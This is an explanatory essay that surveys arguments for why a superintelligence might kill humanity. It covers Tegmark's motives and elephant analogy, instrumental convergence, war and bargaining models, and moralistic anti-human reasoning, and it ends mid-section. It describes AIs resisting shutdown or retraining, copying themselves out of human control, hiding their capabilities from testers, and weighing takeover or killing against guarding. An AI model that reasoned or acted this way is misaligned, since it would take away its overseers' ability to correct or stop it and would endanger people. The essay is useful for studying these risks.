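# Why a superintelligence might eliminate humanity: the proposed motives and the elephant analogy

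## The question and the ideas it needs

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually every intellectual task. Some philosophers and AI researchers argue that such a system could kill everyone, but they give different reasons. Some expect it to remove people because they could get in its way. Others imagine it condemning what people do to the planet. Still others think it would have no interest in people and would kill them in the course of doing something else. These accounts make different assumptions about the AI's goals, so an argument that refutes one may not refute the others.

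In a short passage of his popular book *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) brings together most of the proposed reasons. The book describes twelve futures that might follow the development of advanced AI. In one, called "Conquerors", one or more AIs take control and kill all humans. Under the heading "Why and How?", Tegmark writes that their reasons might be too complicated for humans to understand, or might be straightforward. The AI may view humans as a "threat, nuisance or waste of resources". Even if it does not mind people as such, it may feel threatened by the thousands of hydrogen bombs they keep on hair-trigger alert, which many mishaps could set off by accident. It may disapprove of how humans manage the planet, where they are causing what the journalist Elizabeth Kolbert calls the sixth extinction, the greatest loss of species since an asteroid killed the dinosaurs 66 million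 years ago. Or it may decide that so many people would fight an AI takeover that it is not worth taking chances. *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, Conn's (2017) summary for the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, includes only threat, nuisance and waste of resources.

Tegmark then imagines a group of elephants 100,000 years ago discussing whether the recently evolved humans might one day use their intelligence to kill the entire elephant species. "We don't threaten humans, so why would they kill us?" they wonder. Tegmark doubts they would ever guess that people would smuggle tusks across the Earth and carve them into status symbols, even though plastics that work better cost much less. The elephants might also ask how such small, weak creatures could kill them all. They would have to foresee that humans would invent ways to remove their habitat, poison their drinking water and fire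 bullets through their heads faster than sound.

The story supports the claims that a superintelligence might have a motive, and might use a method, that no human would think of. The elephants think that because they are harmless, nobody has a reason to kill them. They wrongly assume that animals are killed only for being dangerous. Someone who says that an AI would leave people alone because they could not hurt it is reasoning in the same way. If a person cannot picture how a computer program would kill eight billion people, that is only weak evidence that it could not. Tegmark expects that a large enough gap in intelligence would produce "not a battle but a slaughter".

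The elephant story cannot show that a motive to eliminate humanity will exist. Elephants who failed to foresee the ivory trade would also have failed to foresee wildlife reserves, and their ignorance gave them no reason to expect one more than the other. To argue that there will probably be a motive, and not only that we might fail to guess it, a writer needs a general account of what AIs are likely to pursue.

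### Goals and intelligence

In this debate, a motive is whatever in an AI's goals makes it choose an action that kills people, and it need not involve feeling. Similarly, a chess program can give up a knight to win the game without any hostility toward the knight. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, call "Will AI hate humanity?" the wrong question, since a system may choose a harmful action only because that action makes it more likely to complete a task.

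An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve another goal. If someone takes a job to pay for a boat, earning the wage is an instrumental goal. If they want the boat only so they can sail, owning it is also instrumental, and sailing is the final goal.

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives the example of an AI whose sole final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and an agent can use that skill for any goal. Tegmark illustrates the thesis with tournaments in losing chess, where the programs try to lose but are about as smart as programs that play to win.

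Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals will share instrumental goals such as survival and resources. For example, an AI whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi would have reason to acquire computers and electricity, because they would let it calculate more decimals. It would also have reason to avoid being switched off, because it could then calculate none. The sand counter would have similar reasons. People disagree about how far the claim holds for real systems.

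These two theses provide the general account that the elephant story lacks. If the orthogonality thesis is true, nobody can assume that an AI would value people just because it is very intelligent. If instrumental convergence is also true, an AI could come into conflict with people even if its final goal has nothing to do with them. Bostrom states the consequence in a footnote: "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources."

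Neither thesis gives a probability of extinction, though. The orthogonality thesis says only which agents are possible, and these include a superintelligence that values human welfare as well as one whose goal is to count grains of sand. Bostrom accepts this but adds that the AI with the simple, pointless goal is probably easier to build. Researchers call an AI misaligned when its goals conflict with what its makers or humanity want, so a superintelligent sand counter would be misaligned without being hostile.

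### Death as the aim, as a means and as a side effect

An AI's choice can lead to everyone's death in three ways. In one, death is the aim, because the AI has a final goal that people should die or cease to exist. Tegmark's example is Agent Smith, an AI in the film *The Matrix* that describes human beings as a plague and the machines as the cure. Tegmark notes that some real people are so angry at how humans treat one another and other living beings that they hope a more deserving form of life will replace humanity.

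Death is a means when killing people helps the AI to get something else. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) compares this with executing a criminal, which takes fewer resources than jailing one. An AI with no dislike of humans might find in the same way that wiping them out was the most efficient way to prevent their opposition. For the AI to prefer the "jailing" option, its makers would already have had to instil human values in it with some success. (In the United States an execution usually costs more than a life sentence, because of the trials and appeals that the law demands. But people created those safeguards because they value the life of the accused, so the exception rather helps the argument.)

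Death is a side effect when the AI causes it by pursuing something else, without aiming at it or needing it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares this kind of extinction to the daily slaughter of insects on freeways. Drivers don't set out to kill the insects, and don't need them dead to make their journeys. Such an AI is indifferent to human survival, meaning that it gives it no weight, for or against. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if powerful AIs do not care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

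Tegmark later stressed this possibility himself in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (2023), which replaces the elephants with the West African black rhino. He writes that humans, who didn't hate rhinos, drove it extinct because they were smarter and had other plans for its habitat and horns. He suggests that an AI might remove the oxygen from the atmosphere to reduce metal corrosion, but says people would much more likely die from some "banal side effect" that they, like the rhinos, could not predict. Most entries in the 2017 list, by contrast, are reasons for killing people on purpose.

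The line between a means and a side effect is not always sharp. *But why would the AI kill us?* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the subject, who said that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, "but you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". An AI that takes apart human bodies for material acts on people more directly than a driver acts on an insect. One test is whether the plan would fail if the victims somehow stayed alive. An AI that kills people to stop them switching it off fails if they live and can still reach the switch. An AI that wants people's atoms needs only the atoms, so by this test their deaths are a side effect. Killing elephants for ivory is closer to a means, because the hunter wants only the tusk but shoots the elephant to stop it from resisting.

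The table below applies these distinctions to Tegmark's list. It also records whether each motive requires the AI to preserve itself and whether it requires any attitude to humans, since people who disagree about extinction mostly disagree about assumptions of this kind. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the reasoning behind 209 optimistic, pessimistic and neutral conclusions about existential risk from AI in interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. The optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and in their beliefs about what causes what. The pair that the study examines most closely, the optimist Yann LeCun and the pessimist Roman Yampolskiy, both treat human extinction as unacceptable. The guests of one podcast are a narrow sample, but they include several of the best-known people on each side.

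| Motive on Tegmark's list | How death comes in | Does it need self-preservation? | Does it need an attitude to humans? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans are a threat | Means | Yes, of the AI or of its goals | No |
| Humans are a nuisance | Means | No | No, if a nuisance is just an obstacle |
| Humans are a waste of resources | Side effect if the AI takes what people live on; means if it kills them to end their consumption | No | No |
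| Humans might set off hydrogen bombs by accident | Means | Yes, of the AI or of something it values | No |
| Humans are causing a mass extinction of species | Aim if the AI condemns humanity; means if it wants to save other species | No | Yes, if it condemns them; otherwise only a goal that covers other species |
| Many humans would fight a takeover | Means | Yes, of the AI or of its control | No |

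Human death is the aim in only one row of the table, and only on one reading of that row. It is also the only row in which the AI must hold something against people, so showing that AIs will not hate humanity would not rule out the other motives. Three of the six motives depend on self-preservation, though in a looser sense than the word suggests. Bostrom points out that a program that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any particular copy, and more reason to make sure that something with its goals carries on. The table omits Tegmark's remaining possibility, a reason too complicated for humans to understand, because nobody can say what it assumes.

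### Extinction, mass death and takeover

Sienicki and Sienicki define extinction to mean that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. A catastrophe that killed billions but left some survivors would be mass death, not extinction. In a takeover, AI systems gain control that humans cannot reverse, whether or not anyone dies.

Tegmark's other scenarios show that these outcomes don't always occur together. In "Benevolent Dictator" a superintelligence rules the world with total surveillance, and people live long and mostly pleasant lives, so there is a takeover but no other kind of catastrophe. In "Reversion" an engineered pandemic cuts the world's population to about 100 million. Robots under an AI's control teach the survivors medieval farming and clear away all modern technology, and at the end an explosion destroys the last robots and the AI. More than nine in ten people die, but humanity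 survives and no AI rules it afterward. In "Descendants" humanity goes extinct without a massacre, because AIs give every human an adorable robot child and phase humanity out through a global one-child policy. Elephants have so far suffered mass death without dying out.

The difference between mass death and extinction matters morally as well as for accuracy. Tegmark argues that losing 100% of humanity would be more than 10% worse than losing 90%, because extinction would also take away every descendant who might otherwise have lived, perhaps over billions of years.

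It matters for the argument too, because extinction is much harder to bring about. People live scattered across the planet, and some of them depend far less than others on power grids and supply chains. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore ask anyone who predicts extinction to explain what would kill the survivors. Suppose that *F* is some dangerous process that an AI sets going, and *Q* is the probability that humanity avoids extinction if *F* happens. The probability of extinction by that route is then

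P(*F*) × (1 − *Q*).

If *F* had a 20% chance of happening and *Q* were 90%, the result would be 2%. These figures are illustrative, and Sienicki and Sienicki give no estimates. Many arguments about AI catastrophe are arguments that P(*F*) is high, and include little about *Q*.

The AI's motive affects *Q*. An AI that wanted a world without humans would have reason to search for the last survivors. One that killed people to stop them interfering could stop once the survivors were too few and too weak to interfere, unless monitoring them took more resources than killing them. If death is a side effect of some project, whether anyone survives depends on how far the project's physical effects reach. Stripping the atmosphere of oxygen would eventually kill even people in bunkers, once their supplies ran out, while covering one continent with solar panels would leave most of humanity alive.

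## Humans killed because they could interfere

Three of the reasons on Tegmark's list are that humans are a threat, that they might set off their hydrogen bombs, and that many of them would fight a takeover. In each case, killing people would be a precaution, because those left alive might stop the AI from achieving its goals. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an indifferent AI would kill people for the Earth's energy anyway, and gives interference as a further reason.

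The argument is strongest for an AI with very large plans. Suppose it expects to run a project across many star systems for billions of years. Human interference in the first few years could ruin the whole project, while killing humans would take some effort at the start. Even a small chance of interference might then outweigh that effort. People could not easily talk the AI out of it, because even a sincere promise not to interfere would not bind their children or the next government.

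### Four ways to interfere

People could interfere most directly by switching the AI off or retraining it. Retraining would defeat the AI's plans as surely as a shutdown, because an AI retrained to have a new goal would stop working toward the old one. (Whether having a goal gives an AI a reason to resist is a separate dispute.) Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, expect companies to do both routinely. An AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40% is worth much less to the owner than a replacement that overlaps by 80%. The law lets the company replace the AI, and governments would help if the AI resisted. An AI that killed only the chief executive who ordered the shutdown would then face a larger coalition. It therefore has reason to treat anyone who would side with the company as an opponent, which might be everyone.

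This explains how a dispute with one company could become a motive against all of humanity. But the AI only needs people to lose the power to shut it down, which could happen without killing them. Copying itself to computers that no human controls would already remove most of the threat.

Humans who could no longer switch off a superintelligence might still be able to build another one. Soares points out that they would have just shown they can. The second AI could be a match for the first, even if humans alone were not. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which Soares wrote with Yudkowsky, presents this as the main danger from humans. The argument does not require that people can hurt the AI themselves. Comparing us to ants therefore does not refute it, since ants are harmless to us partly because they cannot build anything dangerous.

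An AI could try to stop people from building a rival without killing anyone. Training an advanced AI takes specialised chips, which come from a handful of factories, and data centres that use as much electricity as a city. An AI that controlled both could stop a rival project early. Soares replies in a footnote that taking people apart "sounds much easier than building pervasive monitoring", because people would try to get around the monitors. His objection is stronger in the long run, since better methods might let people build a dangerous AI with less hardware. But the first AI would also be improving, probably faster, and a rival built in secret would start far behind it.

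Nuclear war threatens an AI only while it depends on things that bombs can destroy. An early superintelligence would probably run in ordinary data centres, on the ordinary power grid, with chips from factories that would take years to rebuild. People could wreck these by accident, as in Tegmark's example, or on purpose to stop the AI. A milder option is to shut down the global internet, which might be necessary to counter a rogue AI, according to a RAND report cited by Salib and Goldstein. But the obvious precaution for the AI is to disarm people rather than kill them. The world has roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads and eight billion people, and an AI that could kill all the people could presumably disable the warheads. Trying to kill everyone might also provoke the nuclear launch that the AI wants to prevent.

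Unlike the other threats to the AI, human resistance to a takeover arises because the AI tries to take over. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* suggests that killing many people might make a takeover more likely to succeed, and might help an AI that had won most of the power to keep it. Failed attempts could also kill many people, for example through a pandemic. On the other hand, an AI that spared people might keep some of them as allies for a while. Its rough guesses are that, if industrial expansion does not wipe humanity out, the takeover itself would kill about 25% of people on average and have a 5% chance of killing everyone. The subject is speculative, but it makes sense that the second number is much lower, since an AI could stop killing once it had broken the resistance.

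### When the motive is strong enough

That people could interfere is not enough to show that an AI would kill them. It would also have to do better by killing them than by guarding against them. The comparison needs four quantities, each measured as a share of the total value that the AI puts on its plan:

- *q* is the loss it should expect from human interference after it has taken the best non-lethal safeguards.
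- *s* is the cost of those safeguards.
- *k* is the cost and risk of killing, including the chance that the attempt fails and the loss of any help that living people would have given.
- *c* is the value that the AI places on human survival.

If the AI spares humans, it can expect 1 − *q* − *s* + *c*. If it kills them, it can expect 1 − *k*. So it kills when

*q* + *s* > *k* + *c*.

The table works through three cases with illustrative numbers, not estimates. To keep the sums simple, the numbers for the weak AI leave out the resources that safeguards would require.

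| Illustration | *q* + *s* | *k* | The AI kills if *c* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very powerful AI (*q* one billionth, *s* one trillionth) | about one billionth | near zero | about one billionth |
| Weak AI, killing is easy | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Weak AI, killing is risky | 0.05 | 0.20 | −0.15 |

The very powerful AI has almost nothing to fear from people and would lose almost nothing by killing them. If it is completely indifferent to their survival (*c* = 0), it kills them for a gain of about a billionth of its plan. If it values their survival even slightly more than that gain, it lets them live. It would also spare everyone if the loss from killing them (*k*) were two billionths of its plan, which is small enough to be described as "near zero".

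The weak AI has a much stronger motive to kill when killing is easy. It would spare people only if it valued their survival at 3% or more of everything it wanted to achieve, so a faint preference for keeping them alive would not be enough. When killing is risky, it leaves people alone even if it is indifferent to them. The negative number in the last row means that it would attack only if it wanted people dead quite badly.

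Much of the disagreement is therefore about *k*. A review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in Lawfare lists three questions the book does not settle, including whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. The book tells a story about how a disaster might happen, but a review on the blog Astral Codex Ten notes that the story is only an example. An AI planning an attack would also find *k* hard to estimate, because nobody has ever exterminated humanity, and it would have to get the estimate right the first time.

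### The cost of guarding against humans

The figures for the very powerful AI come from Paul Christiano, a prominent AI alignment researcher, who replied to Soares in the comments under *But why would the AI kill us?*. Christiano wrote that even a moderately advanced civilization could spend much less than a trillionth of its resources and have much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of being "seriously inconvenienced by humanity". He thought a weak AI was far more likely to kill people to prevent interference, because it might struggle to stop them any other way, or might threaten to kill them and then do so.

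Another commenter responded to the point about monitoring by arguing that the AI could assign several superintelligent police to every human, and that running them would take little energy compared with what human bodies use. The police could also look after people's homes and machinery. The AI would already have robots and software that humans could not defeat, and would only need some more copies.

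A rough calculation suggests that policing humans would take very little of the energy available to an AI that has spread beyond the Earth. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies use about 800 gigawatts. If the police used the same amount, they would need about two parts in a thousand trillion of the Sun's output. But they would also need nearly a quarter of the electricity the world now generates, which would be a heavy burden for an AI that had just taken over today's power stations.

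Soares's footnote may also understate the resources needed to kill everyone. An AI would have to find everyone, including people in hiding, which requires building much of the monitoring system it was trying to avoid. It could stop running the system once everyone was dead, but the more resources the AI has, the smaller the share this would save.

Christiano's reply shows that, for a very powerful AI, the threat from humans is too small to outweigh much else. Whether the AI cares about people by even a billionth therefore matters more than anything they could do to it. But the reply does not show that a completely indifferent AI, the kind Soares was writing about, would spare people. If *c* is zero, any gain from killing them is enough, however small.

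### Whether they would fight or make a deal

Besides killing people or guarding against them, the AI could negotiate. A war destroys things that both sides want, so there should usually be some agreement that both prefer to fighting. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) applies this idea to AI, using political scientist James Fearon's 1995 model of war. The paper covers AIs that have roughly human-level power, pursue goals that conflict with ours, and can reason about what their opponents will do.

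In the model, two sides dispute a pot of resources. Suppose the AI has a 60% chance of winning a war for the whole pot, and each side would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the pot by fighting. The AI can then expect 60% − 10% = 50% from war, and humans can expect 40% − 10% = 30%. Any deal that gives the AI between 50% and 70% is therefore better for both than war. This holds even if the two sides have nothing in common, as long as each can get some of what it wants from a share of the pot. To explain a war, one has to explain why the two sides failed to reach such a deal.

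One explanation is that humans and the AI disagree about who would win. If humans in the example thought the AI had only a 30% chance of winning, they would expect 60% of the pot from fighting and would offer the AI no more than 40%. The AI would refuse, since it expects 50% from a war. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely between humans and AIs because AI capabilities are hard to measure, nobody has seen a war between the two, and each side might analyse the same evidence very differently.

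An AI could show humans how capable it is, but it may have good reason not to. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models a case in which humans would halt a highly capable AI if they knew how capable it was. Let *V* be what the AI gains by continuing, and η the chance that testers catch it hiding its abilities. Provided that highly capable AIs are not too common, all of them hide their abilities if hiding costs less than (1 − η)*V*. Even those that share human values do so, so catching an AI hiding its abilities would not prove that it was hostile. Greater intelligence may not help, because, as *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out, the parties' incentives, not their lack of ability, make this kind of bargaining fail.

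Even with perfect information, a deal can fail because neither side can trust the other to keep it. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) calls this a commitment problem, and mentions research arguing that rational parties fail to cooperate only because of problems with information or commitment. Goldstein expects rapid growth in AI capabilities to cause commitment problems. Suppose everyone agrees that the AI has a 30% chance of winning a war this year and will have a 90% chance next year. If humans fight now, they can expect 60% of the pot. If they wait, the AI will be able to get 80% by fighting, so humans can demand at most 20%. The AI would promise to leave them 60% permanently to avoid being attacked while it is weak, but nobody could make it keep that promise next year.

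In this example, humans have the reason to strike first. The AI can work that out too, which gives it a reason to hide, escape or attack before they do. Mohseni models a gentler version, in which humans can halt the AI's development after a first period. They halt it if they expect to be worse off later, even when some later arrangement would have been better for both sides. A binding commitment by the AI would solve the problem, but whoever enforced it would have to control an AI that might by then be able to outwit them. Mohseni concludes that people should set up any such arrangement while they still have leverage.

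Goldstein's third cause of war affects how far a war would go. Human enemies have often limited their wars by respecting borders, sparing cities or exchanging prisoners. These limits work partly because both sides have cities and prisoners. An AI might have no civilians or territory, so it would gain nothing from a rule that protected them. Such a war might be harder to stop short of mass death, even if both sides wanted to stop it.

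Salib and Goldstein reach a more pessimistic conclusion with a simpler model, a prisoner's dilemma in which humans and AIs each choose whether to attack the other side or ignore it. If both ignore each other, each gets 3,000 points. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with less than if they had left each other alone.

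Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the result depends on the order of the payoffs. They assume, for example, that attackers have the advantage over defenders, and they note that other games might fit the situation instead. They also define "attack" broadly. A company retraining an AI counts, and so does anything the AI does to permanently stop humans from pursuing their goals, including a takeover in which nobody dies. The model therefore gives a reason to expect a struggle for control, but it is much less informative about whether the winner would kill the loser.

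A peace treaty would not resolve the conflict, because nobody would be left to sue if one side broke it. Threatening AIs with punishment would not help much either, since they already expect humans to shut them down. If humans gave AIs a right not to be shut down, AIs could not count on humans to keep respecting it. Salib and Goldstein propose instead that AIs should be able to own property, make contracts and sue. For example, an AI might sell people a cure for a cancer in return for computing power. Each trade would be small enough for a court to enforce, and the prospect of many more would give both sides something to lose. In the game, if future trade raised the value of peace from 3,000 to more than 5,000, attacking a peaceful partner would no longer be the better choice. Attacking would still be the best reply to an attack, however, so each side would also have to believe that the other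 wanted peace. Barnett's *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024) likewise suggests giving AIs the autonomy they ask for and many of the legal rights of adult humans.

Mohseni doubts that trade would protect people for long. An AI that does not care about humans will leave them at least as well off as they were before AI only if

*x* < (1 − *θ*) + *γ*.

Here *x* is the share of resources that people need to be as well off as before, *θ* is how independent of them the AI is (1 means fully independent), and *γ* is the damage they can do to it if bargaining fails, as a share of what it could produce. Suppose people need 5%. If the AI is 97% independent and they can do 1% damage, the right-hand side is only 4%, so they end up worse off. Salib and Goldstein reply to this kind of worry that human work might stay useful to AIs for a long time, even if AIs are better at everything, because AIs would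 have more valuable things to do with their own time. Mohseni accepts that this could keep *θ* below 1, but it would still have to be far enough below. People could fall below their old standard of living without dying, and Mohseni grants that an AI that wanted nothing people have could leave them alone.

Mohseni advises people to preserve their ability to harm an AI, whereas Soares treats their ability to cause trouble as a reason for the AI to kill them. Both can be right, because the two abilities affect opposite sides of the inequality. Damage that people could do only if the AI attacked them raises *k* and protects them, while damage they might do even if it left them alone raises *q* and endangers them. For example, having human workers run the AI's power stations mostly protects people, whereas a secret laboratory that is building a rival AI mostly endangers them. Nuclear weapons do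 both, since people might fire them in retaliation or by mistake.

### When the motive would be strongest

An AI that kills people because they could interfere must have goals that reach well beyond its current task, or it would have nothing worth killing people to protect. It must expect people to get in the way and think killing them is safer than disarming them, taking their chips or making a deal. It must also place little value on their lives, though how little depends on how powerful it is, as the table showed.

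The bargaining models do not apply to the most powerful AIs. Salib and Goldstein set aside systems that need nothing from humans and could destroy them without risk, and Goldstein compares such a contest to people stepping on anthills. But an AI that powerful would also have little to fear from humans. An AI that relied on people for electricity, repairs and new chips would have a lot to fear from them, but killing them would destroy its own support.

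The dangerous period would come in between. The AI could do without human workers by then and would probably win a fight, so *k* would have fallen. It could not yet watch everyone with few resources or survive the loss of its data centres, so *q* + *s* would still be high. This period might never occur. If AIs learned to police humans with few resources before they had enough robots to replace human workers, guarding would always be the better choice.

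An AI that saw humans as a threat might still prefer to wait. If it expected to be far stronger in a year, it would face danger from humans only for that year, and might not think an attack worth the risk. But an AI that expected its makers to replace it next month would lose its chance to act if it waited, and AI companies replace their models often.

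## Humans killed because of what they do to the planet and to animals

An AI might also kill people because it objects to what they do. In Tegmark's version, it disapproves of how humans manage the planet and drive other species extinct. A superintelligence with a police robot for every human would be safe from them, but it might still kill them if it thought they were ruining the Earth.

Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, describes such a motive in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), an essay on the dangers of powerful AI. Models learn about morality in training, and their developers also instruct them how to behave. Amodei thinks a model could take these ideas to extremes and decide that exterminating humanity is justifiable because humans eat animals or have driven some species to extinction.

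This fits Amodei's account of training, in which a model first picks up many humanlike motives and characters, which he calls personas, from a vast amount of human writing. Later training mostly selects among these personas and does less to give the model a new goal. Human writing contains plenty of stern moralists, so a model might end up resembling one. He finds dangers like this more plausible than the claim that training will inevitably make AIs seek power, which he thinks rests on hidden assumptions.

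He lists several other motives that have little to do with strategy. A model trained on science fiction about AIs that rebel against humanity might expect to rebel too. A model might conclude that it is playing a video game, which it wins by defeating all the other players. It might develop a personality that we would call psychotic, paranoid or violent in a human. It might want power for its own sake, as some people enjoy the idea of being "evil masterminds". A company's tests could miss any of these motives, because models behave differently in different circumstances.

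Greater intelligence might fix some of these problems. An AI might understandably think it is playing a game, since companies train models in huge numbers of artificial environments. But that is a factual mistake, and a superintelligence should be good at finding its own mistakes. A moral judgement against humanity, however, may contain no factual mistake. If the orthogonality thesis is right, an AI could know everything about people and still condemn them.

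### Arguments for ending human life

People have already written the case against humanity, so an AI would not have to invent it. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, which dates from 1991, wants everyone to stop having children for the sake of the rest of nature. Its motto is "May we live long and die out." The Gaia Liberation Front, a fringe group, calls humanity a cancer on the biosphere and wants it exterminated. Efilists, who take their name from "life" spelled backwards, would end all sentient life, including wild animals, to prevent suffering.

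Antinatalists think it is wrong to bring new people into existence, and generally want humanity to die out by having no children. But according to *Introduction: Better never to kill?*, most of them, including the philosopher David Benatar, find the idea of killing other creatures abhorrent. An AI that took its ethics from antinatalists would therefore probably try to talk people out of having children. It would choose extermination only if it followed the fringe who accept killing, or adopted the antinatalists' low opinion of human life without their objection to murder.

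People could act on these ideas too. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) imagine terrorists who use AI to plan the murder of everyone, some seeking justice for harm to the environment and others wanting to end human unhappiness. In the scenario where AIs decide to kill, they harvest people and the rest of the biosphere for fuel and building materials, not for moral reasons.

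The philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2017), in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, imagines an AI that opposes human existence out of kindness. It reasons better than humans about science and ethics, and it fully respects their interests. It discovers that humans and other animals suffer much more than they realise, and that bad experiences almost always outweigh good ones in their lives. They don't see this because evolution has given them what Metzinger calls an "existence bias", a drive to go on living whether or not it is good for them. The AI also notices that people consider it more urgent to relieve suffering than to make a contented person happier, so it gives priority to reducing suffering. Since nobody can suffer from not existing, it concludes that non-existence would be best for all future conscious beings on Earth.

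Metzinger says that the scenario is "not a prediction". The scenario also does not require killing, since the AI might try to convince people to bring their existence to a peaceful end. But he expects that humans would immediately declare war on the AI. They would then threaten its plans, and it would have to give up or fight. A benevolent AI could then have the same reason to kill people as an indifferent one.

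The AI might also be wrong that human life is not worth living, as Metzinger acknowledges, or it might make human life worth living by altering people's brains. Wild animals would still suffer, and he thinks even a superintelligence probably could not end their suffering.

Gloor, in *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, objects that the AI's conclusion depends on what its makers mean by "ethics". If the AI learns what people value from their choices, it will see that they choose to go on living and will have no grounds for calling this a bias. An AI that instead tries to work out what people would want if they were better informed and more consistent might call it a bias, but its makers would have to choose one of many ways to work this out. Gloor also thinks that an AI that counts only pleasant and unpleasant experiences misses something important, the goals that give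 people's lives meaning.

Haggstrom (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, quotes Bostrom's example of an AI whose makers tell it to do what is morally right. If the right action is always the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering, the AI might convert the universe into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Human brains do not produce pleasure efficiently, so everyone would probably die, though not because the AI had condemned anyone.

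Bostrom would rather keep the Milky Way for humans and other animals and let the AI have the other hundred billion galaxies. Haggstrom shares this preference but doubts that it is moral by the AI's standard, since it might mean having 10²⁴ happy beings in our galaxy when there could have been 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. He adds that if every sentient being suffers more than it enjoys, the best possible total of enjoyment minus suffering is zero, and the AI would try to exterminate all sentient life.

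### What the AI would have to believe

For an AI to kill humanity over its treatment of nature or animals, four things would have to be true:

1. The AI cares about nature or animals for their own sake.
2. It judges that humans do more harm than good by that standard.
3. It finds killing humans better than any other remedy.
4. It places no value on human lives or rights that would stop it.

Yudkowsky and Soares would doubt that an AI would care about nature. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its online supplement, *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, they argue that a superintelligence is unlikely to want anything humans would recognise as valuable. They expect it to destroy the rest of the biosphere along with humanity. But some researchers are trying to make AIs care about nature. *Beyond the greenwash* (2026) discusses "bioaligned" models,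 which value living systems, and suggests that such values might help to restrain AIs that pursue their own goals. Its preferred outcome benefits humans, the biosphere and the AI. An AI that learned to value only the biosphere would be much more dangerous.

The case that humans do more harm than good is strong if the AI counts animals' lives. People slaughter more than 70 billion farmed land animals and over 100 billion farmed fish a year, about 20 for every living person. But if the AI thought that wild animals experience more suffering than enjoyment, it might count the destruction of their habitats in humanity's favour.

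An AI that values elephants because they can think and feel has the same reason to value humans. To justify killing humans, it would have to care more about species or ecosystems than about individuals, or believe that the harm people do outweighs the value of their lives. The second belief would justify killing them only if nothing else could stop the harm.

### Why killing is rarely the best remedy

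An AI that could kill eight billion people could probably also change how they live. It could replace fossil fuels with solar or nuclear power, livestock with meat grown from cells, and most mines with better recycling. It would then have to compare a world without people to a world with these changes, rather than to today's world. Suppose humans do 100 units of damage to nature each year, and new technology would cut this to 3. Killing everyone would then prevent only 3 more units a year. The AI would have to weigh that benefit against the damage from the killing itself and any value it placed on human life.

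If the AI wanted fewer people, it could get them to have fewer children. With one child per couple, as in Tegmark's "Descendants" scenario, the population would fall from eight billion to about 60 million in seven generations.

The best argument for killing people is that it might be faster than changing how they live. An AI might be able to spread a deadly disease long before it could rebuild the world's farms and power stations. Rebuilding would take decades, and the species that died out in the meantime would not come back. People have killed animals they valued for similar reasons, as when wildlife managers culled elephants to protect vegetation. The AI would not have to survive. Metzinger points out that a fully rational superintelligence would have no difficulty ending its own existence if it saw good reasons to. It might expect nature to recover without it, as large mammals have done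 in the evacuated zone around Chernobyl.

But an AI that destroyed civilisation before it had a replacement would be taking a large risk with the planet and animals it wanted to protect. Nobody would be left to run the world's 400 or so nuclear reactors, make chemical plants safe or feed the animals in factory farms. If the AI relied on power stations run by people, it would stop working too, and could not repair the damage or deflect an asteroid later. An AI that expected to replace those power stations in ten years would usually do better to wait.

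Some values could still lead to killing even when an AI had better technology. The table compares the main ones.

| What the AI values | Remedy short of killing | Would it still kill people? | What happens to wild nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species and ecosystems | Clean energy, food that needs little land | Only if other remedies were too slow | It survives |
| The rights of each animal | An end to farming and hunting | No, if humans have rights too | It survives |
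| A planet without human influence | Moving people off the Earth, or persuading them to have no children | Perhaps, if it was in a hurry | It survives, but the AI's own machines may have to go |
| Punishment for past harm | None, because technology cannot undo the past | Yes, if it thought death was the right penalty | It survives |
| As little suffering as possible | Altering brains so that they do not suffer | Yes, if ending lives was easier or more certain | The AI destroys it, because wild animals suffer |
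| As much pleasure as possible | A preserve for existing creatures | Yes, unless it gave them extra weight | The AI converts it into something else |

An AI that wanted to save the planet would have one of the weaker reasons to kill everyone, because it could get nearly all of what it wanted in other ways. An AI that wanted the least suffering or the most pleasure would have a stronger reason, but it would kill the elephants as well. Only an AI that wanted to punish humans would have a firm reason to kill them and spare everything else, and even that AI would have to hold babies, and people who had done little harm, responsible for what others did.

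### Whether AI would need the living Earth

The British scientist James Lovelock thought that concern for the planet would make AIs protect people. He and the biologist Lynn Margulis developed the Gaia hypothesis, the idea that the Earth is a self-regulating system in which living things help keep conditions fit for life. For example, the Sun has become about 20% brighter over 3.5 billion years, but the Earth has not overheated, partly because living things have removed carbon dioxide from the air.

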